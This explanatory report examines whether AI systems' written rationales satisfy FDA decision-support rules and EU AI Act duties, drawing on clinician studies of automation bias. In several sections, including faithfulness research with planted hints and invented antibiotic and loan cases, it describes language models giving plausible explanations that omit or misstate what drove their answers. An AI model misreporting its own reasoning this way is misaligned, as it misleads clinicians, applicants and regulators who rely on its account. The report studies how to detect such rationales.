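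The FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. For instance, the software could show how the patient's data match a guideline's criteria or how the patient compares with a reference database. The agency expects adequate background information even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload, so a company would gain little by displaying a long chain of thought.

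The guidance includes worked examples of software that passes or fails on this criterion:

| Software | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease | Passes | Shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and flags missing data |
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs using clinical studies | Passes | Provides the full studies and identifies those closest to the patient |
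| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram | Fails | Does not adequately disclose its inputs or the key variables behind its recommendations |
| Ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies | Fails | Does not provide the full studies or identify those closest to the patient |

The mammogram software does not meet the rules on showing the basis of a recommendation, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and summarises its performance. It fails partly because the doctor cannot tell whether the developer kept the validation data independent of the development data, or whether the results would hold for other patients.

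### Why urgent uses fail

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency connects this to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Urgency makes a doctor more likely to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

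The FDA may therefore oversee a software function in one use but not in another. One of its examples estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software. If the software used the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would oversee it as a device. The agency also does not intend to enforce the rules against software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but it does oversee software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

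Until January 2026, the FDA also counted urgency against software under the third criterion. In an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the agency had removed urgency from that criterion but still considers it under the fourth. Urgency now matters because it keeps doctors from checking the software's recommendation. Even a completely faithful explanation is no use to a doctor who has no time to review it.

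### An antibiotic and its reasons

The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This is one of the functions that the agency allows to recommend a single option when only one is appropriate. Suppose a language model does this job (the patient, the guideline and the model's text are invented).

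A woman comes to a clinic with a bladder infection. The clinic's guideline recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole unless the patient has taken it in the past three months. Those patients should get nitrofurantoin if their kidneys work normally. The model recommends nitrofurantoin, with an explanation in five statements.

| Statement | Where the doctor can check it |
|---|---|
| She has no fever or back pain. | The examination and notes |
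| She took trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole six weeks ago. | The medication record |
| Her kidney function is normal. | Her latest blood test |
| After a recent course, the guideline recommends nitrofurantoin. | The guideline |
| The recent course is why the model chose nitrofurantoin. | Nowhere in the record or the guideline |

The first four statements form an argument that the doctor can check in full. If they are true, nitrofurantoin is the right drug under the guideline, whoever or whatever suggested it. The last statement is about the model's own processing, and the doctor cannot test it during the appointment.

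The developer can test whether the earlier course determined the model's choice by deleting it from the record and running the model again. Without that course, the guideline points to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. If the model still recommends nitrofurantoin, the earlier course did not determine its choice.

Suppose a model recommends nitrofurantoin for almost every woman with a bladder infection, and a test therefore shows that the rationale it gives for one patient is unfaithful. The drug is still right for her and the argument for it is sound, so her doctor loses nothing by accepting it.

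The next patient has also taken trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole recently, but her kidneys work poorly. The model recommends nitrofurantoin again, citing the recent course but not mentioning her kidney function. Everything it wrote about her and the guideline is true, so a doctor will find no error without opening the guideline and seeing its condition about kidney function.

The FDA's other recommendations offer some protection against incomplete rationales. If the company's labelling lists kidney function as a required input, the doctor can check the rationale against a list that does not depend on the model's account of itself. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but a rationale can omit such information even when the software has received it.

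### Does an unfaithful rationale satisfy the criterion?

The answer depends on what "basis" means, which the guidance does not define. Its examples do not mention language models that write their own reasons.

"Basis" could mean the grounds that support the recommendation. The nitrofurantoin rationale would then satisfy this part of the criterion for the first patient, despite being unfaithful. This interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, which is for doctors to rely on their own judgement. A doctor who has confirmed the facts in the record and read the guideline is relying on their own judgement. The FDA also accepts a general summary of the software's method, such as a statement that it uses AI techniques, which could never show what caused a particular output. The agency does not ask companies to show that an explanation is faithful either.

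"Basis" could also mean whatever actually led the software to the recommendation. Some of the FDA's wording supports this reading because it refers to causes. The agency wants companies to identify "the inputs used to generate the recommendations", and it faults the mammogram software because the doctor cannot learn which key variables "influenced the recommendations". Under this reading, if the model chose nitrofurantoin by default, the doctor has reviewed a good argument for the drug but not the basis of the model's recommendation.

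Suppose the company in the mammogram example tried to fix its software by adding a language model, which wrote that breast density and family history were the key variables. If the software had actually ranked the options by age, the doctor would know no more about its key variables than before, but the screen would appear to supply the information the FDA had found missing.

The supporting grounds seem sufficient when the doctor can work through a complete argument using an outside standard, as with the antibiotic guideline. They are much less satisfactory when the recommendation comes from a statistical pattern in 100,000 cases. The doctor then has no guideline that leads to the same answer, and can't judge whether the pattern applies to the patient without knowing which variables mattered. If the report of those variables is false, the doctor has almost nothing to review.

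A company could avoid much of this dispute through design. Conventional software could match the patient's record to the guideline, and a language model could merely put the result into words. An engineer could then compare each sentence with the log of the matching step. A product called UpDoc may come close to this design, although it went through device review. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes UpDoc as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. (MedTech Dive nevertheless reported in 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two may differ on whether a product with a fixed protocol inside counts.)

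Meeting the fourth criterion shows that a company has given professionals the means to check the software's recommendations. It does not show that the software is safe or that professionals actually check the recommendations. Researchers have run experiments with clinicians to study whether they do. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

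### Explanations in devices that the FDA reviews

Software that fails any of the criteria can still reach the market, but usually as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that about 1,450 AI-enabled devices have marketing authorisation. Most went through a procedure for moderate-risk devices, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. In device review, the company must provide evidence about the product's performance, and any explanation shown to users is part of the product under review.

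The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (7 January 2025) says that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase a user's confidence in its output. But it warns that if a company has not designed and validated them well for the intended users, they "could also significantly mislead users". The agency therefore wants companies to validate them "through appropriate testing".

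The draft does not specify the test, but its reference to the intended users suggests a study of whether doctors understand the explanation and use it correctly. Such a study is necessary, but it could fail to detect that a useful explanation is unfaithful. A company would also need an intervention test, like the one that deletes the earlier antibiotic course, to claim that its explanations report the cause of an output.

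The draft's definition of validation, which comes from the FDA's quality rules, supports asking for both. It requires "objective evidence" that a product can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific use. If one requirement is that the software correctly reports why it chose a drug, the software's own statement cannot be the objective evidence that it meets this requirement.

The FDA also describes good practice for testing a device's performance, and much of it would suit a test of rationales. The agency wants companies to fix the study protocol and statistical analysis in advance, keep developers away from the test data and leave the model unchanged after seeing the results. For some devices, it recommends repeated measurements on the same patient. A developer could run the same patient record through a language model 20 times and count how often the recommended drug stays the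 same while the stated reason changes. If the reason often changes, a single rationale is weak evidence of how the software will behave.

The FDA warns that when software rejects low-quality cases, some of them may really be difficult ones, so leaving them out of the results can make a device look more accurate than it is. The same could happen with explanations. Suppose software withholds its rationale in 200 of 1,000 cases because its confidence is low, and 720 of the remaining 800 rationales pass an intervention test. The company could report a pass rate of 90 percent, but if all 200 withheld rationales would have failed, the rate for all 1,000 cases would be 72 percent. The FDA recommends this kind of worst-case calculation for rejected cases, and a regulator could ask for it for withheld rationales too.

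Elsewhere, the FDA notes that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That may be good if the device is useful, but willingness to use software is not evidence that its explanations are accurate, and greater confidence in a misleading explanation would be harmful. The agency itself recognises that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

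The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft, which is labelled "Not for Implementation". Even a final version would consist of recommendations, apart from any legal requirements it cites. The draft shows that the FDA knows explanations can mislead, but it does not require any company to test whether they are faithful.

### The 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI makes device review harder, because a user can type almost anything and the software may answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for advice in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on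 a representative sample.

The paper proposes judging the risk of a function on two axes. One is how far the software directs or takes action, from providing information to acting without supervision. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports these examples:

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
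|---|---|---|
| Provides information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts without supervision | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to the output does not make software less directive. Functions for patients may also count as riskier, because patients cannot check the output. The FDA would thus treat the ability to check the output as one factor in the level of risk, whereas under the exemption it is a pass-or-fail condition.

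The two axes do not settle how the exemption applies to language models. Law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper leaves open whether a particular function is a device. The discussion paper also does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

For functions that are devices, the FDA is considering an approach modelled loosely on the way doctors qualify. A company would first run the finished product through a large set of tests outside clinical care, then confirm its performance in more realistic settings. Innolitics lists ten areas for the initial tests. Several of them touch on explanations:

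- **Calibration:** false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.
- **Communication:** the tests look at how well users understand the output, and at automation bias.
- **Robustness:** the tests repeat runs, paraphrase questions and change the order of the inputs.

None of the ten areas covers whether the software's stated reasons are faithful. The robustness tests come closest, because they change the input and observe the output. A company could turn them into intervention tests by changing the facts that a rationale cites and recording whether the recommendation changes as the rationale implies. That would be a modest addition to tests the FDA is already considering.

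The paper also proposes that the experts who grade these tests be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model, even when the "expert" is itself a language model. Independent graders help determine whether an answer is medically right. But if they read only the rationales, they are judging whether the reasons are plausible, and their independence will not help them detect a false report of how the model reached its answer.

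### Confidential files on foundation models

Many medical products will use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, from another company. The device company may know little about how the developer trained the model or when it will change. The FDA's paper suggests that developers could voluntarily give the agency information about their models in confidential "device master files". A device company could then refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, test results for subgroups of patients and a commitment to announce updates.

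Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's plan to evaluate the final device as people will use it, not the foundation model alone. This makes sense for rationales too, since the instructions and patient data that a device company adds could change both the recommendation and its stated reasons.

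The files could help the FDA understand a model, but doctors would have no access to them. A company therefore could not use a confidential file to satisfy the requirement that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation. The listed contents also do not include evidence that the model's explanations are faithful. But a device company can run the antibiotic test without knowing anything about the model's internals, because it only has to edit the patient's record and compare the outputs. It would have to repeat the test after each update, so the commitment to announce updates is one of the more useful items in the file.

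Model developers might not file anything. The FDA acknowledges that they may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

### The comments

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device, which would preserve the exemption for clinical decision support.

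Groups representing health-care providers have a different priority. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Their case is strong on the narrow question of rationales. Though a doctor can check a prescription against a guideline, only someone who can rerun the software on altered records can find out whether its stated reason affected the recommendation.

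People also disagree about when companies should produce the evidence. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would save money under this policy, but the argument has some force for models that change often. Monitoring would be less effective at catching unfaithful rationales. Independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real outputs would notice a wrong drug, but if the drug was right, they would not notice that the model gave a false account of why it chose it unless someone also reran the cases.

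A company needs pass criteria for these tests, whether it runs them before or after launch. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper proposes setting the criteria in advance, which is difficult when outputs vary. It is even harder for rationales, because two differently worded reasons may both be acceptable, and two nearly identical ones may not both accurately describe how the model reached its recommendation. An intervention test is easier to set criteria for, because the company can state beforehand how the recommendation should change, whatever words the model uses.

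The providers' demand would not by itself change the rules for exempt software, because Congress wrote the exemption into the statute and the FDA's discussion paper concerns devices. A company whose antibiotic software is exempt does not have to submit the software, or any test of the reasons it gives, to the FDA before a doctor uses it.

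## Clinicians and machine explanations: what the studies found

The FDA's exemption for decision support software assumes that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will not simply follow it. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing clinicians both right and wrong AI advice, with or without reasons, and counting how often they followed it. Reasons often raise clinicians' average accuracy, but there is much less evidence that they help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong.

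Automation bias can be severe even when the AI gives no reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A real product would probably make fewer errors, but the experiment shows how strong a bias an explanation would have to counteract.

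### Heatmaps and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of explanations in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw nine cases (The Hospitalist), six of them with an AI model's predictions (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

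Some of the models were biased on purpose. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* puts clinicians' unaided accuracy at about 73 percent. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmap explanations and by 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this drop.

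The biased models' faults should have been easy for clinicians to catch, because the explanations displayed them and clinicians know that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the model, and the doctor has to work out how the model used them. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to reject, so language models might be expected to do better than heatmaps.

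Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

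Supporters of explanations hoped they would build trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Two years before Jabbour's study, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that explanations were unlikely to achieve this in decisions about individual patients. The paper recommended that developers instead validate their models thoroughly, on outside data as well as their own, and warned against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi's research suggests that people find explained AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

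Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, support this position with an argument from the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because clinical studies have shown that they do. Such studies could justify the use of AI in the same way.

The comparison helps a hospital decide whether to use a system at all, but it helps a doctor less with an individual patient, whose case the system may get wrong. Doctors can learn from a study which kinds of patient to worry about, but an explanation is supposed to help with the particular patient, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

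### Radiologists who read the model's reasoning

The most encouraging results come from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

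| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

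(The ranges cover cases in which the explanation was correct and cases in which it was not.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when reasons are compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. Calculated from the percentages and group sizes, the counts are 28 of 92 decisions in the first group and 34 of 120 in the second.

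The radiologists ended up with GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in about 6 percent of all decisions when it gave reasons (28 of 460) and 7 percent when it did not (34 of 480). The rate was slightly lower with reasons because GPT-4 made four errors when it reasoned step by step and five when it did not. Some of the radiologists would presumably have made the same mistakes on their own.

The reasons may still have helped by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. The statistical evidence for a benefit is mixed. Reasons still showed an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

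The radiologists do not seem to have used the explanations to check the diagnoses. In all four cases where the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, the explanation was wrong too, so they had an error to find. When the diagnosis was correct, they followed it slightly more often if the explanation contained an error (94.0 percent) than if it did not (90.8 percent).

Radiologists given the list of five diagnoses did worst, although the list resembles the way doctors normally work through a case. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that radiologists assumed the list covered every possibility. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists' review added more errors than it removed.

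### Right advice and wrong advice

An average can improve while wrong advice becomes more harmful. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. When the AI gave only its prediction, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the images it got right and fell by 14.6 points on those it got wrong. When a language model added reasons, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. The average effect depends on how often the AI is right:

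*average change = share right × gain when right − share wrong × loss when wrong*

With reasons, this comes to (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, or about 7.7 points, compared with about 4.7 without them. A company could truthfully report that reasons improved accuracy by 3 points, even though they made each wrong prediction more damaging. By the same formula, showing reasons would be worse than showing only the prediction if the AI were right less than about 58 percent of the time.

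In this study, one AI model classified the image and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the result, so GPT-4V was not explaining its own decision. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V supported the mistake with recognised warning signs, such as asymmetry. It often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, though it rarely invented one. A company that adds a language model to an existing classifier would be using a similar design.

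Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin condition without a list to choose from. The physicians coped well with wrong advice. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that they did best with the prediction alone and gained least from the language model's reasons. Xu attributes this to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it. But the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because without AI the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to spoil.

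Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system closer to what the FDA recommends, in which doctors see the sources behind a recommendation. The system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and displays the guideline and textbook passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

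Chanda and colleagues then looked separately at the questions on which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Physician thought a passage supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

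Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but usually gave up a correct answer when they thought they saw support for the wrong one. The passages could be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and nobody randomised how supportive the passages were. Physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see the passages as supportive, in which case the passages did not cause them to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues propose settling this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

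Still, these physicians reviewed the evidence more carefully than most doctors would in a clinic. They had to commit to an answer and then rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted. People outside such studies often don't look at sources at all. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1 percent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it.

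### Time and effort

These studies contain little about how long it takes to review reasons. Chanda and colleagues expected a session to last 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per question for two answers and the ratings. Spitzer and colleagues used decision time only as a statistical control. When they adjusted for it and for the length of the texts and answers, the gain from step-by-step reasons over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6.

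The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63. At 240 words a minute, reading the extra 126 words takes about half a minute. By this rough estimate, a radiologist with 100 cases in a day would spend over 50 extra minutes reading, not including any time spent checking the statements against the scan.

More time does not solve the problem by itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that gave 44 physicians 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes per case. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and about 70 percent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic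 reasoning. Those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop on them was about 28 points. The trial did not vary whether the advice came with reasons, so it does not show what explanations add.

Effort matters as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. A clinician can agree with a rationale in one click, but disputing it may mean opening the patient's record, finding the guideline and writing a justification.

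### Do medical rationales give the real reason?

Even a careful reader can judge only what the text contains. Several research groups have tested whether AI systems' medical explanations omit or misstate what determined their answers.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical licensing questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 86 to 92 percent correctly and explained their answers. For each reasoning step, the researchers then blacked out the part of the question behind it and asked again. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer.

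Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the rationales are often unfaithful, but it is weak evidence because a typical exam question describes several findings that all point to the same disease. A good doctor could honestly cite one of those findings and would usually reach the same diagnosis without it. The researchers also write that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares a rate among the few questions the models had got wrong with a rate among the many they had got right. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, so the removals must have harmed more answers than they improved.

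Their hint test is more convincing. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions by keyword and may have missed subtle ones, but that probably doesn't explain rates close to zero. But when the correct answer to every example question was option B, the models showed almost no tendency to choose B on the next one.

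*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimated how much each kind of fact in a medical question affected a model's answers, and compared this with how much influence the model's explanations attributed to it. This method does not require planting anything false. A score of 1 means the two matched perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results, which a doctor would particularly want to know about, tended to have a large effect on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

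If researchers edit an image model's reasoning and the diagnosis changes, the reasoning may have been driving the diagnosis, or the model may just defer to whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that earlier experiments did not separate these two possibilities, and that deference is the dominant problem in medical models that combine images and text.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, as well as those the clinicians used. The newer models give wrong advice less often. But clinicians who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them, so they could catch a smaller share of those that remain.

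### What a reader can catch

Lack and colleagues want developers to stop showing users a model's reasons, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong answer does not ensure that the reader rejects the answer. The heatmaps of bone density support that point, but the recommendation goes too far for doctors. A rationale gives them statements to check, and the radiologists who read step-by-step reasons were the most accurate of the four groups. Still, the studies do not support counting the doctor's review as a safeguard without measuring it. Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report separately on the cases where the system is wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, specialists who had read the reasons failed to catch about 30 percent of the model's wrong diagnoses.

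A doctor who has time to check is most likely to catch a false statement about something they can look up or see, such as a wrong drug history or a shadow that is not on the scan. Judging whether a true statement supports the conclusion is harder, and Chanda's physicians made mistakes in doing so.

An omission is even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. A doctor who has already examined the patient may notice that the rationale ignores her poor kidney function, but one who starts from the rationale probably will not. Doctors therefore have reason to form their own view first, and in Xu and colleagues' study, both the public and the physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own decision. Delaying the advice has a drawback, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis mainly when doctors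 received them early. It also doesn't protect doctors completely, because Chanda's physicians had all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's.

As with the antibiotic recommendation, a careful reader cannot tell that an explanation misstates what caused the answer if everything else in it is true. Suppose a family doctor's referral letter suggests pneumonia, and the model adopts this suggestion but argues for it from the X-ray without mentioning the letter. The hospital doctor sees two opinions that agree and becomes more confident, although the model took its opinion from the letter.

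## The EU AI Act: can a system's own explanation meet a legal duty?

Under the FDA's exemption, a company that shows the basis of its software's recommendations may avoid review. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires explanations, under several provisions. Some serve regulators, some serve the businesses that use AI, and one serves the people those businesses make decisions about. A system's own explanation could therefore help meet one duty and be useless for another.

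The Act places its main duties on high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. One consists of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading students, policing and assessing creditworthiness. The other consists of AI in products that already have EU safety laws of their own, which Annex I lists. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. (These definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.)

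### A refused loan

Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a language-model tool from a software company. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Marta, an applicant, earns €2,400 a month and pays €700 of it on existing debts. The new loan would add €260 to her monthly payments. The tool recommends refusal and writes, "Repayments would take 40 percent of income, above the 35 percent limit." A loan officer agrees and turns her down.

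The arithmetic is correct, since €960 is 40 percent of €2,400. But when engineers reduce her existing repayments from €700 to €500, which lowers the share to about 32 percent, the tool still recommends refusal. When they restore the €700 and change her time at her address from three months to three years, it recommends approval. The tool recommended refusal because of her recent move, not her debts.

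If Marta believes the explanation, she may use her savings to pay off a debt, apply again the following week and get another refusal.

### Five duties a rationale might serve

| Duty | Who owes what to whom | Can a rationale meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The provider must show authorities that the system complies | It contributes only if test results support it |
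| Logs (Article 12) | The provider must build in automatic recording, and the deployer must keep the logs | It does not count as a record of causes |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | The provider must let the deployer interpret the output | It contributes if the provider describes it correctly |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The provider must let the deployer's staff understand and override the system | It contributes if it helps them catch errors |
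| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | The deployer must explain its decision to the person affected | It can satisfy part of the duty if it is accurate |

**Technical documentation** is the closest of the five to a safety case. Under the amended official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must "demonstrate" that the system complies with the Act's requirements. Annex IV requires it to include the general logic of the system, the main design choices, the metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The software company could describe its rationale feature there, with examples. But the sentence about Marta's debts is an output of the system rather than a test of it. One suitable test would be a signed report on how often the recommendation changed when engineers changed the reason cited.

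Small companies may submit this documentation on a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extends the option to somewhat larger ones. The Commission must design the form, and outside assessors must accept it. If the form has no place to report tests of explanations, these companies will have little reason to run them.

**Logs** must record events automatically throughout the system's life, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Deployers must generally keep them for at least six months, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. For most systems, Article 12 does not list the data to record, so the bank's log could contain little more than an application number, the word "refuse" and the rationale. Nobody could use such a log to rerun Marta's application and find out what role her address played.

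A rationale seems to fit best as **information for deployers**. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the current text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of such information.

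The same article requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If cases like Marta's are common, instructions telling the bank that the tool "states the reasons for its recommendation" are not correct. The company could comply without changing the rationale feature by writing instead that the text argues for the recommendation, and that changing the cited reason changed the recommendation in 310 of 500 tests. A loan officer who read this would know not to treat the text as a report of what caused the recommendation.

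**Human oversight** concerns the loan officer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. A rationale is arguably one of the article's "interpretation tools", but it could also increase automation bias. Marta's loan officer can check the 40 percent in seconds and will find it correct, so she has no reason to look at the address. The studies of clinicians showed that seeing reasons can lead people to accept more correct advice without helping them catch more wrong advice. A provider who relies on rationales for oversight would therefore need to test them with loan officers, including on cases where the recommendation is wrong.

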